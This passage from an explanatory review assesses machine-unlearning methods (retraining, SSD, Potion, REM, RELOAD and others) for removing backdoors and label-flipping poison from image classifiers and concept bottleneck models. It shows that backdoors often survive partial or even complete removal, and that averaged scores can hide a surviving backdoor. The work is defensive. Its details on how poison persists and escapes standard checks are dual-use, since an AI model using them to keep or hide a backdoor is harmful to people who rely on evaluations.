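The share of wrong labels among similar images explains the difference. CIFAR-10 had 500 marked images. Finding 80% of them leaves 100, and practically all of those still have the attacker's label, so the retrained model has no correctly labelled marked images to learn from. Among the cats, half of the labels are correct from the start. Once a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones is gone, the share of wrong labels among the remaining cats is

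$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The share of remaining labels that are wrong falls from 50% before removal to 33% when half of the errors have been found and removed, and to 17% when 80% have. Correct labels increasingly outnumber wrong ones, as with the accidental errors in earlier sections.

Of the other methods, only selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did well with a small fraction of the manipulated data, and only against the backdoor. SSD compares how important each parameter is for the examples in $F$ and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately for $F$. With 10% of the manipulated data, it restored accuracy on marked images in about 2 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points on average, and it didn't help with the confused classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters had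 extremely high importance ratios for the backdoor but not for the confusion, which suggests that the network stores a backdoor in fewer parameters.

#### What the test assumes

The examples found were a random sample of the manipulated ones and included no clean examples. A real detector flags some clean examples and tends to find the easiest errors first, so the examples it flags would be a less reliable guide to the errors it misses.

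In one of the additional experiments, on a two-class set of tissue images called PCam, a method called SCRUB removed the backdoor even when much of the poisoned data had not been found. It pushes the model away from its original answers on the poisoned examples that were found, and with two classes the only other answer is the right one. Concepts also have two values, so SCRUB might work better on wrong concept annotations than on wrong species names. Nobody appears to have tried it on a CBM.

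### Methods that work from a partial list

These results date from 2024, and several newer methods do better with incomplete lists. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined SSD in *Potion*, cutting its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% while removing the poison more effectively.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) showed that the success of removal depends on how much the corrupted examples have in common and what fraction of them is found. A model can relearn a whole backdoor from a few remaining examples, whereas a randomly mislabelled image mostly affects the model's answer for that image. Methods designed for one kind of corruption tend to fail on the other.

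REM is designed to handle both. It adds untrained neurons to the network and makes the original part forget the found examples, which also lowers that part's general accuracy. It then trains the enlarged network on the full dataset, including the corrupted examples. All the found examples use the same path through the new neurons, so the corruption tends to collect there, while training on the clean images restores the original part's accuracy. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

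The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images by random mislabelling, by swapping two classes or with a backdoor. These are average accuracies in per cent over all three kinds and ten fractions found, from 10% to 100%:

| Method | Corrupted images, correct labels | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining without the found examples | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
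| Gradient ascent on the found examples | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

REM and retraining are equally accurate on clean test images, but REM is almost 28 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It is still 9 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones. Potion scores low mainly on random mislabelling and similar tasks, which it was not designed for.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs even less data. It assumes that the original training set is gone and that the developer has only a small set of examples with the same type of corruption. The method uses task arithmetic, which treats what a model learns from some data as a direction in parameter space that can be added or subtracted. The paper reports that the method recovers much of the performance lost to label noise and nearly eliminates backdoors.

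*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a method that stores the total gradient at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient of the remaining data from this total gives the gradient of the deleted examples, so RELOAD doesn't need access to them. It takes one step that undoes some of their influence, resets the parameters estimated to be most closely tied to them, and fine-tunes on the remaining data. In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD reached high accuracy on the affected data when only 10 of the poisoned images had been found.

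That result is surprising because the fine-tuning data still contained the other 90 poisoned images, and Goel and colleagues had found that retraining failed with equally few. The comparison methods also performed differently in the two studies. One of them, BadT, did poorly on both kinds of manipulation in Goel and colleagues' tests but beat RELOAD on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, though it needed much more computation. This difference suggests that the rankings depend heavily on the setup.

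### When all the poison is known

Methods that avoid full retraining can fail even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with every poisoned example identified and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method matched retraining against all the attacks.

One of the eight simply continues ordinary training on the clean data, the alternative that the CBM editing experiments left out. Against poison meant to lower general accuracy on CIFAR-10, it worked fairly well:

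| Poisoned images | Before (%) | After continued training (%) | Retrained (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 89.2 | 86% |
| 1,250 | 69.6 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 87% |

But it typically failed to remove targeted attacks, even though test accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. Other methods made the model worse. Retraining only the last layers left accuracy between 43% and 51%, and three methods reduced it to chance level.

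Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why removal is incomplete, which they checked on simple linear models. First, poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, they move the parameters in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates that clean data produce, so further training on clean data barely moves the parameters back, even if it maintains ordinary accuracy well.

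The tests did not include the influence-based edits used for CBMs. These edits use the gradients of the removed examples, so the right-angle problem may affect them less. A large shift would be a bigger problem for them, because they rely on the new parameters being close to the old ones.

The experiments also cast doubt on a common check, a simple membership test based on the loss. The researchers added faint random noise to some training images, which hardly affects accuracy but leaves a detectable trace in the model. After unlearning, most methods appeared to have worked according to the membership test, but the noise test still found traces for all of them. Hu and colleagues' membership test on their edited CUB model calls for the same caution, although it used a more refined score.

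Later work partly qualifies these findings. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that all the poison was known, and found that results varied considerably with the attack's type and setting. For flipped labels, a method that favours sparse parameters gave the best balance between removing the poison and preserving accuracy. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, still regards poisoning as a particularly informative test because it examines the model's behaviour and not just whether the model repeats certain outputs. The paper relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, so it is not separate evidence that unlearning fails.

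### Recovery on the affected inputs

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and 1% of each class carries an attacker's mark. The poisoned model assigns every marked image to one class, which is right for a tenth of them. It has also become slightly worse on ordinary images. A repair fixes the ordinary images completely and leaves the backdoor intact. If the ordinary mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, the scores are:

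| | Clean model | Poisoned | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among 9,900 ordinary images | 8,910 | 8,712 | 8,910 |
| Correct among 100 marked images | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Average F1 | 0.900 | 0.872 | 0.892 |

The repair recovered 71% of the lost accuracy and about the same share of the lost F1, but it recovered nothing on the marked images. A normal test set would contain no marked images, so both scores would show a recovery of 100%.

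Averaging F1 over classes does not reveal the damage here, because the damage is spread thinly over nine classes. Detecting it requires scoring the affected inputs separately, against their correct labels, and reporting accuracy on all other inputs alongside. The attack's success rate is not enough, because a model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still be wrong.

Goel and colleagues also recommend scoring the manipulated training images and new affected images separately. In their smallest confusion tests, new images were hardly affected, but the models kept misclassifying the training images whose labels had been swapped.

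A repaired CBM might predict the right species again while still predicting a manipulated concept incorrectly, so one would want to measure the F1 of each suspect concept on the affected birds as well as task accuracy.

Such a test is less conclusive when groups are small. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so even if a repaired model gets all 29 right, its true failure rate on that species could be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). The developer also has to know which inputs are affected. The developer can identify them if the examples already found share a visible mark or come from the same two classes, but a targeted attack may affect only a handful of inputs that only the attacker knows.
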